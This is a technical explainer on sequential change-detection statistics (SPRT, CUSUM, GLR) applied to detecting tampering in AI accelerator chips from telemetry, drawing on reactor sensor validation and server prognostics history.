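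In continuous monitoring, tampering may start at any time, so a single "normal" verdict is not enough. One approach is to restart the test after every "normal" verdict, with the total reset to zero. In the example, each run on an untampered chip takes 230 readings and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so false alarms come about every 230,000 readings. At one reading a minute, that is one false alarm every 160 days for a single chip, but more than 600 a day for 100,000 chips.

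Restarting also delays detection. Suppose tampering begins when the total is −2.3, halfway to the lower limit. The monitor needs about 115 readings to cancel the evidence already gathered for normality. There is also a 10% chance, rather than the intended 1%, that the run will end in a "normal" verdict and the search will have to restart from zero. The CUSUM test reduces this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. This makes it equivalent to a repeated SPRT with its lower limit at zero (Polunchenko, 2016, *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*).

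### Checking sensors in a nuclear reactor

The closest industrial precedent for a chip monitor began at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Reactor Signal Validation and Sensor Surveillance Applications*, Humenik and Gross (1989) used the SPRT to check instruments at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho. The instruments monitored the fuel's metal cladding for breaches by counting delayed neutrons, which certain fission products emit. Two detectors measured the same process, so the difference between their signals should have averaged zero. If the SPRT indicated a nonzero average, one of the detectors had probably failed, but the test could not show which.

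Humenik and Gross ran the test on 700 real readings, with both error probabilities set to 0.001. The table shows their results for data with no offset. The last column gives the estimated number of complete runs, which is 700 divided by the observed average.

| Shift the test was designed for | Average readings, theory | Average readings, reactor data | Fixed-size test | Complete runs possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
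| 1.0 | 14 | 15 | 39 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 58 | 156 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 307 | 166 | 850 | 4 |

For the two larger shifts, the test was about as fast as theory predicts. The detectors commonly produced six readings a second, so even a run of 100 readings would take only 17 seconds, whereas the methods then in use often took two to ten minutes. The test made no errors in these 45 runs, but that is too few runs to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand, because the same result would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 5%.

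The last row is the most relevant to chips because tampering is likely to cause small shifts. In that row, the observed average was little more than half the predicted one, and it came from about four runs. Humenik and Gross acknowledge that the SPRT becomes less accurate when used to detect shifts smaller than one standard deviation. A monitor for hidden components would be looking only for shifts that small.

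Argonne later measured a false-alarm rate on much more data. In *Spectrum-Transformed Sequential Testing Method for Signal Validation Applications*, Gross and Hoyer (1992) ran the test on two neutron detectors that they knew were working, so every alarm was false. They designed the test for a false-alarm rate of 0.01 but measured 0.073 over 16 windows of 1,000 readings each. They attributed the excess to correlation between successive readings. When they subtracted the eight strongest periodic components from each signal, the rate fell to 0.009.

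Copying this filter in a tamper monitor would be risky. The curve it subtracts has the same mean as the original signal, so a curve fitted after the tampering would absorb a constant shift, just as a baseline would. The summary is also unclear about whether it counts false alarms per reading or per completed run, and Wald's limits control only the rate per completed run. The sevenfold excess is still a useful warning, because it arose in a steady reactor, a much calmer environment than a data centre running AI jobs.

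### When residuals are not normally distributed

The reactor readings also failed standard checks for a normal distribution. Humenik and Gross found that this did little harm, because the test was seldom more than 10% slower than predicted and often faster. Gross and Hoyer agreed that non-normal data cause far fewer errors than correlated data.

A 2003 article in Tech Briefs, a NASA technology magazine, took the opposite view. It said that the SPRT has "unacceptably large" rates of false and missed alarms when residuals aren't normally distributed, but gave no figures. The article describes an alternative that fits the distribution to the data, developed by Randall Bickford of Expert Microsystems and James Herzog of Argonne. It also says that Expert Microsystems sells software that includes the new method.

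For small shifts, theory partly supports the more relaxed view. A test for a shift of 0.2 adds up hundreds of readings, and the sum of many independent readings is close to normal even if the individual readings are not. A single extreme reading also has a limited effect, since a residual of 10 adds only 1.98 to the total. In a test for a shift of 1, the same residual would add 9.5, enough to trigger an alarm by itself.

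Getting the spread wrong is more dangerous. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the false-alarm probability in the worked example rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. This could easily happen with GPUs, whose spread changes with the workload.

### Predicting each sensor from the others

Subtracting one detector's signal from another's requires two detectors. In the 1990s Argonne developed the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), which uses readings from the whole set of sensors to estimate what each one should read. The SPRT then tests the difference between the measured and estimated values.

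MSET stores a library of snapshots from normal operation, each containing the readings of all the sensors at one moment. When a new snapshot x arrives, MSET compares it with the stored ones and gives more weight to those that resemble it. The estimate is a weighted sum of the stored snapshots:

estimate = A·w, where w = (Aᵀ ⊗ A)⁻¹ (Aᵀ ⊗ x).

Each column of A is a stored snapshot, and ⊗ is a measure of similarity that replaces ordinary multiplication. The first factor in w corrects for stored snapshots that resemble each other. Suppose a server reports 612 watts, but its temperatures, fan speeds and clock speeds match snapshots in which it drew about 600. MSET would estimate roughly 600 watts, about 12 watts below the reported value. Unlike the power formula given earlier, MSET doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the sensors are related.

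The most independent assessment comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, written for the NRC by University of Tennessee engineers, appeared in three volumes between 2006 and 2008. Its first volume describes MSET as a form of kernel regression, a standard statistical method, with proprietary formulas for measuring similarity. It also warns that the estimates are unreliable when conditions fall outside those in the library. For an AI chip, a new kind of model or a software update could create such conditions. The operator would then need to add snapshots to the library, and an attacker could try to get tampered ones included.

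Like the power formula, MSET can hide part of a shift, because its estimate for a sensor depends partly on that sensor's own reading. The third volume of the NRC review measures this with a quantity it calls auto-sensitivity. At a value of 1, the estimate follows the fault exactly, so the residual is zero and no amount of data will reveal the fault. At 0.3, the residual would show only 70% of the shift, and the SPRT would need about twice as many readings. A fault in one sensor can also distort the estimates for others, so the alarm may point to the wrong sensor.

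In 1996 the Department of Energy paid for a six-month comparison of MSET and two other monitoring systems on data from the Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida, but funding problems prevented any formal testing that could have measured MSET's error rates. The NRC review still judges MSET to have been clearly the most advanced of the three, which carries some weight because one of the rival systems came from the University of Tennessee. The abstract of *Application of a model-based fault detection system to nuclear plant signals* (1997), from Argonne and the plant's owner, praises MSET's sensitivity, accuracy and speed but gives no figures.

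Even so, power companies found MSET useful. A commercial version at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona detected a failed temperature sensor and failing seals on a reactor coolant pump. In 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea of monitoring instruments this way, but it endorsed no particular method and set 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to use such monitoring to calibrate safety instruments less often.

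### Sun's servers

Kenny Gross, who co-wrote both Argonne papers on the SPRT, later worked at Sun Microsystems, which made business servers. *Towards Dependability in Everyday Software Using Software Telemetry*, by Gross, McMaster and colleagues, reports that Sun had used MSET on large database servers and to detect "software aging", the gradual loss of memory and other resources in long-running programs. The paper describes this earlier work as extremely labour-intensive and tests a more automated version on a game similar to Tetris.

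Sun also applied these methods to hardware. *Advanced Electronic Prognostics Through System Telemetry and Pattern Recognition Methods* (Lopze, 2007) describes a system that continuously collected readings from Sun's servers and analysed them with MSET and the SPRT. *Prognostics in Data Centers* (Urmanov and Bougaev, 2009), a talk at Stanford, lists what the servers could measure: temperatures, voltages, currents, vibration, humidity, sound, and software measurements such as processor use and queue lengths. A small server had dozens of sensors and the largest had thousands.

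Sun's examples of faults are encouraging for tamper detection, because a badly spliced circuit might leave similar traces. A failing connector caused a slow upward drift in voltage. Cracked solder joints opened and closed as the temperature and load changed, which made power supplies reset. But the slides show selected examples of faults that Sun already understood, and leave out how many faults the system missed and how often it raised false alarms. Sun was also looking for parts that were getting worse, whereas a well-made splice might cause one small change and then remain stable.

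### Oracle's electromagnetic fingerprints

The next step was to measure computers from outside. All electronics emit weak radio signals as currents switch on and off, and the pattern depends on the components. Sun's patent *Using EMI signals to facilitate proactive fault monitoring in computer systems* proposes placing antennas near a computer to detect faults from this electromagnetic interference (EMI). Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and its patent *Detecting counterfeit electronic components using EMI telemetric fingerprints* (Dhanekula, Gross and Lewis, 2012) extended the idea to finding counterfeit parts.

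*Counterfeit Device Detection Using EMI Fingerprints* (Wetherbee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in more detail, for equipment such as transformers and electricity meters. An operator holds an antenna near the device and repeatedly switches the power between high and low. The antenna can be as simple as a wire with some of its insulation stripped off. A radio receiver records the emissions from about 1 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. Software divides this range into narrow bands and selects those with the strongest signals. The fingerprint is the record of how each selected band changes over time.

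The software then compares the fingerprint with those of "golden systems", devices that the manufacturer has confirmed to be genuine. In Oracle's approach, MSET can learn from the genuine device, and the SPRT can then test whether the other device's signals depart from MSET's estimates. The patent's background section mentions hidden "spy chips" as well as counterfeits, and the same comparison could in principle reveal an added component.

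This is close to the ideal audit for the SPRT. The inspector controls when the test starts and what the device does during it, and the measurements do not pass through the device's own firmware. The main difficulty is that one model can have several legitimate fingerprints, because manufacturers often change internal parts without changing the model number. Wetherbee and colleagues warn that comparing a genuine device with the wrong reference fingerprint is likely to flag it. Their solution is to compare the device with every known configuration and accept any match, but each extra reference gives a tampered device another chance to pass. If it had a 1% chance of matching each of 20 references, independently, it would pass 18% of the time.

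The evidence for these later uses is much weaker than the evidence from Argonne. A patent must describe an invention but needn't report how often it fails, and companies have little reason to dwell on failures in their papers and slides. There is still outside interest. *Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening* (Richman, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial system for identifying counterfeit chips with ordinary laboratory equipment, although two of the five authors work for the company that makes the system. The results from Argonne, Sun and Oracle are also not independent of each other, since Gross took part in the work at all three. For a verifier who needs a measured false-alarm rate to compare with the designed one, the best figures in this line of work are still those from two neutron detectors in Idaho.

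## Watching for a change at an unknown time: CUSUM

The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, suits continuous monitoring better than an SPRT that restarts after every "normal" verdict. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection, and nuclear inspectors call it Page's test.

### Page's procedure

CUSUM keeps one running total, S, which starts at zero. Each new residual x updates it by the rule

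S = max(0, S + x − k),

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds h. Subtracting the *reference value* k makes the total tend to fall on an untampered chip, where x averages zero. The *threshold* h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. For each measurement, the monitor has to remember only the current value of S.

The best k is half the shift that the verifier wants to catch. For a shift d, the log-likelihood ratio of a residual is

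d·x − d²/2 = d·(x − d/2).

With k = d/2, each step of CUSUM is therefore the log-likelihood ratio divided by the constant d, which changes the scale but not the evidence. A residual of d/2 is equally probable with and without tampering, so it leaves the total unchanged. Higher residuals raise the total and lower ones reduce it. The total falls by an average of d/2 per reading on an untampered chip until it reaches zero, and rises by the same average amount on a tampered chip.

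Suppose an idle chip's power readings have a normal spread of 2 watts, and after the fourth reading someone adds a component that draws 2 watts. The shift is 1 in units of that spread, so k is 0.5, and the verifier sets h to 5.

| Reading | Residual x | x − k | Plain sum of x − k | CUSUM total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
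| 4 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 5 | +1.6 | +1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | +2.3 | +1.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 9 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

No residual in the table reaches 3, so an alarm based on single readings above 3 would not have gone off. CUSUM goes off six readings after the tampering. It also estimates when the tampering began, by taking the first reading after S was last zero. Here that is reading 5, which is correct. With a real chip, the verifier could compare the estimated date with maintenance records.

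### Why the total restarts at zero

Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, describe CUSUM as a repeated SPRT with limits of zero and h. A new SPRT begins after each reading that leaves S at zero. In the example, readings 1 and 2 form the first SPRT, readings 3 and 4 are each a separate SPRT, and readings 5 to 10 form the last.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, these SPRTs last just under two readings on average on an untampered chip, and about one in 500 ends in a false alarm. The mean number of readings before a false alarm, called the *average run length to false alarm*, is therefore about 500 times the average SPRT length, or about 940.

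The restart matters because a chip's normal readings last month are no evidence that nobody has tampered with it since. Without restarts, the sum falls by 0.5 per reading on an untampered chip, so after a day of readings at one a minute it would be around −720. If someone then added the component, the sum would take another day to climb back to zero, or another year if the chip had been running normally for a year. Leaving out k as well would not help, because the sum would then wander further from zero in both directions and eventually cross any threshold by chance.

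Page chose zero as the lower limit by intuition, and other statisticians later proved that it was the best choice. For example, the earlier SPRT for a shift of 0.2 takes about 340 readings on average to detect tampering that begins just after a restart, but about 450 if tampering begins at the worst moment. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate (k = 0.1, h = 41) takes about 370 readings at worst. It is slower than a freshly restarted SPRT because it restarts more often, which creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so its threshold has to be higher.

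### How long until an alarm

A designer needs to know how h affects both false alarms and the *detection delay*, the number of readings between the start of tampering and the alarm. The statistician David Siegmund found a formula that gives both approximately:

average run length ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²).

Here Δ is the residual's mean minus k, and b = h + 1.166. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². Adding 1.166 corrects for overshoot, since the total moves in jumps and usually lands somewhat beyond a limit.

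For k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. On an untampered chip, Δ is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the average run length is

(e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ (476.3 − 7.2) / 0.5 ≈ 940 readings.

On a chip with a shift of 1, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the average is

(e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 5.17 / 0.5 ≈ 10 readings.

The six readings in the worked example were therefore somewhat lucky.

Siegmund's approximation is good enough for most design work. In the course notes *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) lists a threshold of 5.071 for an average run length of 1,000 at k = 0.5, and Siegmund's formula gives 1,008 for that threshold. The formula is much less accurate without the 1.166 correction. Basseville and Nikiforov compare several approximations for a case equivalent to k = 1 and h = 3, where the exact average run length to false alarm is about 2,000. Siegmund's formula gives 2,070 with the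 correction and 198 without it. For exact values, a designer can use the free software that Knoth (2024) documents in *Package 'spc'*, which also handles a mean that drifts gradually.

The formula shows why CUSUM can keep false alarms rare without adding much delay: the average run length to false alarm grows exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows only linearly. In the example, raising h from 5 to 6 increases the average time between false alarms from 940 readings to about 2,570 and adds only two readings to the average delay. A verifier watching thousands of chips would need a much higher h.

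A false alarm can come much sooner than the average suggests. The time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so an untampered chip with an average run length of 940 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 readings. Detection delays vary too. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows CUSUM detecting a simulated shift of 0.1 after 60 readings, but by Siegmund's formula, the average delay for those settings is about 250 readings, with a false alarm about every 1,000. Anyone judging a proposed monitor should ask for the average and spread of both times rather than rely on a single plot.

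Like the SPRT, this rule detects only increases. To catch drops, the monitor needs a second total that adds −x − k instead of x − k. The false-alarm rates of the two totals add up, so the pair has an average run length of 470 instead of 940. Raising both thresholds to about 5.7 restores the average run length to 940 but increases the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.3 readings to 11.7.

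### What "optimal" means

Textbooks often call CUSUM optimal. Two theorems support this, both about *worst-case delay*. If tampering begins at a given reading, after a given sequence of normal readings that has not caused an alarm, a procedure has an average detection delay over everything that could happen afterwards. Its worst-case delay is the largest such average over all possible starting times and earlier readings.

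Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, introduced this measure in 1971. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, Lorden's early work on detecting changes arose largely from collaborations with researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. Lorden considered all procedures whose average run length to false alarm is at least some number γ. As γ grows without limit, the smallest worst-case delay that any of them can achieve approaches

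ln γ / (d²/2),

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit. The denominator d²/2 is the average evidence per reading on a tampered chip, and ln γ is roughly the evidence needed to keep false alarms that rare.

The result is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes what happens as false alarms become extremely rare. It does not prove that CUSUM is best at any particular false-alarm rate, and the formula is only a rough guide at ordinary rates. For γ = 940 and d = 1, the formula gives 13.7 readings, compared with about 10 from Siegmund's formula.

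George Moustakides closed this gap in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ greater than 1 (as stated in Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009, *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*). If the designer sets the threshold so that the average run length to false alarm is exactly γ, no procedure with the same or a longer average run length has a smaller worst-case delay. For very small values of γ, the proof requires a slight change to Page's rule, which makes no difference in practice.

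For CUSUM, the worst possible earlier readings are those that leave S at zero when tampering begins. The worst-case delay is therefore the delay from a fresh start, which Siegmund's formula gives. Assuming the worst case is not very pessimistic, because in the example above S is zero after about half of all readings on an untampered chip. The measure also suits a security problem, because an attacker who can calculate S from the chip's readings could wait until S is zero to begin tampering.

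Bourazas's looser statement of the theorem is not quite right in implying that CUSUM has the shortest average delay for a change that is present from the start. Starting S at 2.5 instead of zero would detect such a change in six or seven readings instead of ten, and would barely affect the average run length to false alarm. A verifier might well use this head start when a chip returns from repair, since that is a likely time for tampering.

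### Three other charts

The older *Shewhart chart* uses only the latest reading and raises an alarm if it is too high. To match CUSUM's average run length of 940, it needs a limit of about 3.07. It then takes 52 readings on average to detect a shift of 1, five times as long as CUSUM. The difference is larger for small shifts. With a false alarm every 10,000 readings, the Shewhart chart takes about 6,800 readings to detect a shift of 0.1, while a CUSUM designed for that shift takes about 600.

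The Shewhart chart detects large shifts faster than the CUSUM. At a shift of 4, it takes 1.2 readings on average, compared with 2 for the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, it also maximises the probability of detecting a change at the first reading after it happens. Bourazas notes that users often run the two charts together. On a governed chip, the Shewhart chart would respond quickly to something crude, such as a disconnected sensor, while the CUSUM would detect small additions more slowly.

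The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, is a running average in which old readings gradually lose weight:

Z = λx + (1 − λ)Z.

The monitor raises an alarm when Z exceeds a limit. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives a longer memory. An EWMA is easy to explain to an operator because Z estimates the current size of the shift. It can also beat a CUSUM whose k is poorly matched to the true shift. However, it does not restart after a run of low readings, which can delay the alarm. With λ = 0.05, an alarm limit of 0.4 and a true shift of 0.5, and ignoring noise, Z takes about 31 readings to reach the limit from zero, but about 41 if low readings have left it at −0.3. Basseville and Nikiforov cite simulations from 1966 in which CUSUM detected small changes better than both the EWMA and the Shewhart chart.

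The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* is the closest competitor. CUSUM tracks the evidence for the single most likely starting time, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time. Its total, R, also has a simple update rule:

R = (1 + R)·exp(d·x − d²/2).

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is exactly optimal for a different goal. It has the shortest average delay when a monitor runs for a very long time, restarts after each false alarm, and only much later faces a real change. Moustakides and colleagues calculated both kinds of delay numerically. The table gives their results, in readings, for an average run length to false alarm of 10,000.

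| Shift | Worst case: CUSUM | Worst case: Shiryaev–Roberts | Distant change: CUSUM | Distant change: Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

A distant change may be the more realistic case for a chip that will be in service for years. But at a shift of 0.1, Shiryaev–Roberts detects such a change with only 3% less delay than CUSUM, and it is 13% slower in the worst case. It has a clear advantage only at a shift of 0.01, where detection takes about half as long as the average wait for a false alarm, so neither procedure is much use at this false-alarm rate. CUSUM seems the safer choice against an attacker who can time the change.

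### When the size of the shift is unknown

The verifier does not know how much power a hidden component will draw. Basseville and Nikiforov suggest setting the design shift to the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. CUSUM is optimal only if the true shift matches the design shift. The table shows the average delay, from Siegmund's formula, for three values of k when the threshold allows one false alarm every 10,000 readings.

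| True shift | k = 0.05 (designed for 0.1) | k = 0.25 (designed for 0.5) | k = 0.5 (designed for 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 605 | 1,490 | 2,830 |
| 0.2 | 245 | 350 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 49 | 73 |
| 1 | 42 | 18 | 15 |

Setting k too large can delay detection much more than setting it too small. If the true shift is 1, the smallest k takes 27 more readings than the best choice, or less than half an hour at one reading a minute. If the true shift is 0.1, the largest k takes over 2,200 more readings than the best choice, or about a day and a half.

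The penalty gets worse as false alarms become rarer. When the shift is smaller than k, the total tends to fall even on a tampered chip, and only a chance run of high readings can trigger the alarm. The delay then grows exponentially with h, as the time to a false alarm does, so an attacker who knew k would try to keep the shift below it. With one false alarm per million readings, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 takes about 113,000 readings to detect a shift of 0.1, or 79 days at one reading a minute. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,500 readings, or 25 hours.

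A simple remedy is to run several CUSUMs on the same residuals. Suppose a verifier runs one with k = 0.05 and one with k = 0.5, and sets each to give a false alarm every 20,000 readings. Together they give at most about one every 10,000. The pair takes about 730 readings to detect a shift of 0.1 and about 16 to detect a shift of 1, compared with 605 and 15 for the best single CUSUM for each shift. The pair is slower for shifts in between, taking up to 85 readings to detect a shift of 0.5 when the best single CUSUM takes 49, but adding a third CUSUM would narrow that gap.

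The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates the shift from the data instead. For every possible starting time, it uses the average residual since then as its estimate of the shift, and calculates the evidence for a shift of that size. If n residuals since the supposed start add up to T, the evidence is

T² / (2n).

The test raises an alarm when the largest of these values crosses a threshold. In the ten-reading example, the largest value comes from starting at reading 5. The six residuals from reading 5 onward add up to 8.2, so the estimated shift is 8.2/6 = 1.37 and the evidence is 8.2²/12 = 5.6. CUSUM, designed for the true shift of 1, reached 5.2 on the same data. The GLR test needs a higher threshold because it fits the shift to the noise as well as to the tampering, which exaggerates the evidence on untampered chips too. The higher threshold delays detection, but the extra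 delay becomes a negligible fraction of the total delay as false alarms become rarer.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every reading adds another possible starting time to check. After a year of one reading a minute, there are more than 500,000. A *window-limited* GLR test considers only recent starting times, but it can miss a slow attack. With a window of one day, or 1,440 readings, a shift of 0.05 adds only about 1.8 to the average evidence (1,440 × 0.05²/2), far too little for a reliable alarm. Running the test for longer does not help, because old readings leave the window as fast as new ones enter. The window has to be longer than the time needed to detect the smallest shift that matters.

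Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, propose a combination that needs less computation. It estimates the shift from a short window of recent readings and uses that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update. Old evidence stays in the total after the readings leave the window. They prove that the method matches CUSUM's first-order performance as false alarms become very rare, if the window also grows, but more slowly than the detection delay.

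That guarantee may not help much with the tiny shifts that matter for chips. An average of w readings has a variance of 1/w, and errors in the estimate reduce the evidence. If the method uses this average without restriction, the mean evidence per reading on a tampered chip is

d²/2 − 1/(2w).

For a shift of 0.1 and a window of 50 readings, this is 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005, so the evidence falls on average even though someone has tampered with the chip. The average is positive only if the window has more than 1/d² readings, which is 100 in this case. Restricting the estimate to plausible shifts would help, but a few parallel CUSUMs are simpler and easier for an outsider to check.

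### A known baseline and a lasting change

The optimality theorems also assume that the readings are independent, that the designer knows exactly how an untampered chip behaves, and that the change is permanent. At least the first two assumptions are likely to fail for telemetry from a working chip.

Correlation between readings raises CUSUM's false-alarm rate. In an example from Bourazas with k = 0.5 and an intended average run length of 200 readings before a false alarm, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive readings cuts the average to 38. The usual solution is to predict each residual from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are close to independent. This restores the intended false-alarm rate, but correlated readings still provide less information about a lasting shift. With a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift of 0.1 in the original residuals becomes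 a shift of only 0.023 in the standardised prediction errors, so detecting it takes many times as many readings as it would without correlation.

In their paper on window-limited CUSUM, Xie and colleagues argue that errors in the baseline are negligible if there is enough historical data, but detecting a small shift can require a lot of it. The two-week baseline described earlier was uncertain by about 0.3 watts, or 0.03 standard deviations for a busy chip. If the baseline is too low by that amount, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 3,000 readings instead of every 10,000. If it is too high by as much, the average detection delay rises from about 600 readings to 1,000.

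An attacker may also be able to make the change temporary. Suppose the component adds a shift of 0.1 but is on only half the time, in bursts much shorter than the detection delay. The average shift is then 0.05, which equals the k of a CUSUM designed for 0.1, so the total has no tendency to rise or fall. The average delay increases from about 600 readings to 1,600. If the component is on a quarter of the time, the delay is about 3,500. A lower k would detect the bursts sooner but would take longer to detect a component that stays on. A single short burst is even harder to detect, because 100 readings with a shift of 0.1 raise the total by only about 5 on average, and the threshold is 39. After the burst, the total tends to fall back to zero, which erases the evidence accumulated so far.

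## Setting the alarm threshold for a fleet

A verifier can choose the threshold h by working backwards from the number of false alarms it can investigate in a year. Xie and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average run length, which is how often false alarms occur if the test restarts after each one. If N chips each give r readings a year, and the verifier can tolerate F false alarms a year across the whole fleet, each chip needs an average run length of

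γ = N·r / F readings.

When false alarms are rare, Siegmund's formula simplifies enough to solve for h:

h ≈ ln(2k²γ) / (2k) − 1.166.

The mean delay in detecting a shift of 2k, the size for which the test is designed, is then about

(ln(2k²γ) − 1) / (2k²) readings.

### 100,000 chips

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, and each gives one independent residual an hour. (Earlier examples used a reading a minute, but readings that close together are unlikely to be independent.) The verifier wants to detect a shift of 0.1, or one extra watt on a busy GPU with a normal spread of 10 watts, so k is 0.05.

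At a rate of one false alarm every million chip-hours, the fleet would have some 880 false alarms a year, or 17 a week, because it accumulates about 877 million chip-hours a year. A single chip would have one only every 114 years. The table shows the trade-offs of having fewer false alarms.

| False alarms a year, whole fleet | Average run length of one chip | Threshold h | Mean detection delay |
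|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 114 years | 84 | 63 days |
| 100 | 1,000 years | 106 | 81 days |
| 10 | 10,000 years | 129 | 100 days |
| 1 | 100,000 years | 152 | 119 days |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 years | 175 | 138 days |

Reducing false alarms from 880 a year to one less than doubles the delay. The delay depends on the logarithm of the run length, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires ln 10, or about 2.3, more evidence. A tampered chip supplies 0.005 per reading on average, so the extra evidence takes 460 hours, or 19 days, to accumulate. A fleet ten times as large would also add 19 days. Running a second total on every chip to detect decreases would add six days.

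The strongest argument for accumulating evidence is that an alarm based on single readings would take more than 50,000 years on average to detect the same shift, because it would need a limit of about six standard deviations to keep the fleet to one false alarm a year.

The delay is far more sensitive to the size of the shift. Halving the shift to 0.05 raises the delay from 119 days to 430, even with a test designed for the smaller shift. The calculation assumes that the residuals are independent, the baseline is exact, and the normal distribution remains accurate for events that happen once in 877 million readings.

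### Correlated readings

Even hourly residuals may be correlated with earlier ones, or *autocorrelated*, because a training job can last for weeks and a hot spell for days. The effective number of independent readings among n correlated ones is about

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals, ρ₂ between residuals two readings apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.92 and the correlation fades geometrically, the sum in the inner brackets is 11.5 and the divisor is 24. A day of hourly readings then contains only as much information about a lasting shift as one independent reading.

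With one independent reading a day and the same target of one false alarm a year for the fleet, the mean detection delay rises from 119 days to about six years, by which time the operator may well have retired the chip.

Ignoring the correlation and leaving h at 152 would be worse. Each chip would raise a false alarm every two or three months, and the fleet would have roughly half a million a year. The sevenfold excess that Argonne measured on its reactor detectors had the same cause, but those readings were less correlated and the intended false-alarm rate was much higher.

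Adding up estimated correlations is unreliable because the correlations at long gaps are small and numerous. Comparing averages is simpler. If hourly residuals were independent, the average of a week's 168 readings would have a standard deviation of 1/√168, or 0.077. If weekly averages from clean chips instead have a standard deviation of 0.38, a week provides about as much information as seven independent readings (1/0.38²). The verifier should repeat this with monthly averages. If a month provides hardly more information than a week, the baseline is probably drifting, and collecting more readings will help much less than the formula implies.

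One remedy is *whitening*, the method described earlier of testing the errors in predicting each residual from the one before. With a correlation of 0.92, the whitened residual is

(xₜ − 0.92·xₜ₋₁) / √(1 − 0.92²).

The usual threshold formula then applies again, but a lasting shift of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02, so the mean delay is still six years.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) seems to contradict this, calling correlation "completely irrelevant" when tampering, or any other change, affects only the constant term in a series of this kind. But the paper measures the change in that constant, which is what the series gains at each step beyond the part carried over from the previous reading, so it is already whitened. If the readings themselves shift by 0.1, the constant changes by only 0.008.

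Whitening also requires an accurate estimate of the correlation. With two weeks of hourly readings, the verifier can estimate it to within about 0.02. If the verifier uses 0.90 when the true value is 0.92, the fleet will have more than 50 false alarms a year instead of one.

A second remedy is to space the readings further apart. Taking one a day reduces the correlation between neighbouring readings from 0.92 to 0.14, but it discards about a quarter of the information and lengthens the delay to nearly eight years. A third is to keep every reading and find the threshold h by simulation. The verifier replays long blocks of clean telemetry, which preserves the correlation within each block, and raises h until false alarms are rare enough. In this example h would have to rise from 152 to about 2,900, and the delay would again be about six years. The target run length of 100,000 years is also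 far longer than any clean record, so the verifier can't simulate it directly and has to extrapolate from lower thresholds.

All three remedies can restore the intended false-alarm rate, but none recovers the lost information. To recover it, the verifier has to remove the cause of the correlation. If warm air entering the server keeps the residuals high all afternoon, adding the air temperature to the baseline would make them smaller and more independent.

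### Baselines fitted to too little data

A baseline fitted to n independent readings has a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the baseline is too low, an untampered chip's residuals rise, which partly cancels k. In a fleet, the few chips with the worst baselines produce nearly all the false alarms. The table shows the results of Siegmund's formula for the 100,000 chips, with h set at 152 for one false alarm a year.

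| Clean readings used for each chip's baseline | Typical baseline error | False alarms a year, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (six weeks) | 0.032 | about 7,000 |
| 8,766 (one year) | 0.011 | about 30 |
| 49,000 (5.6 years) | 0.0045 | about 2 |

With six weeks of data, nearly 6% of the chips have a baseline error larger than k, so their totals rise on average even though nobody has tampered with them.

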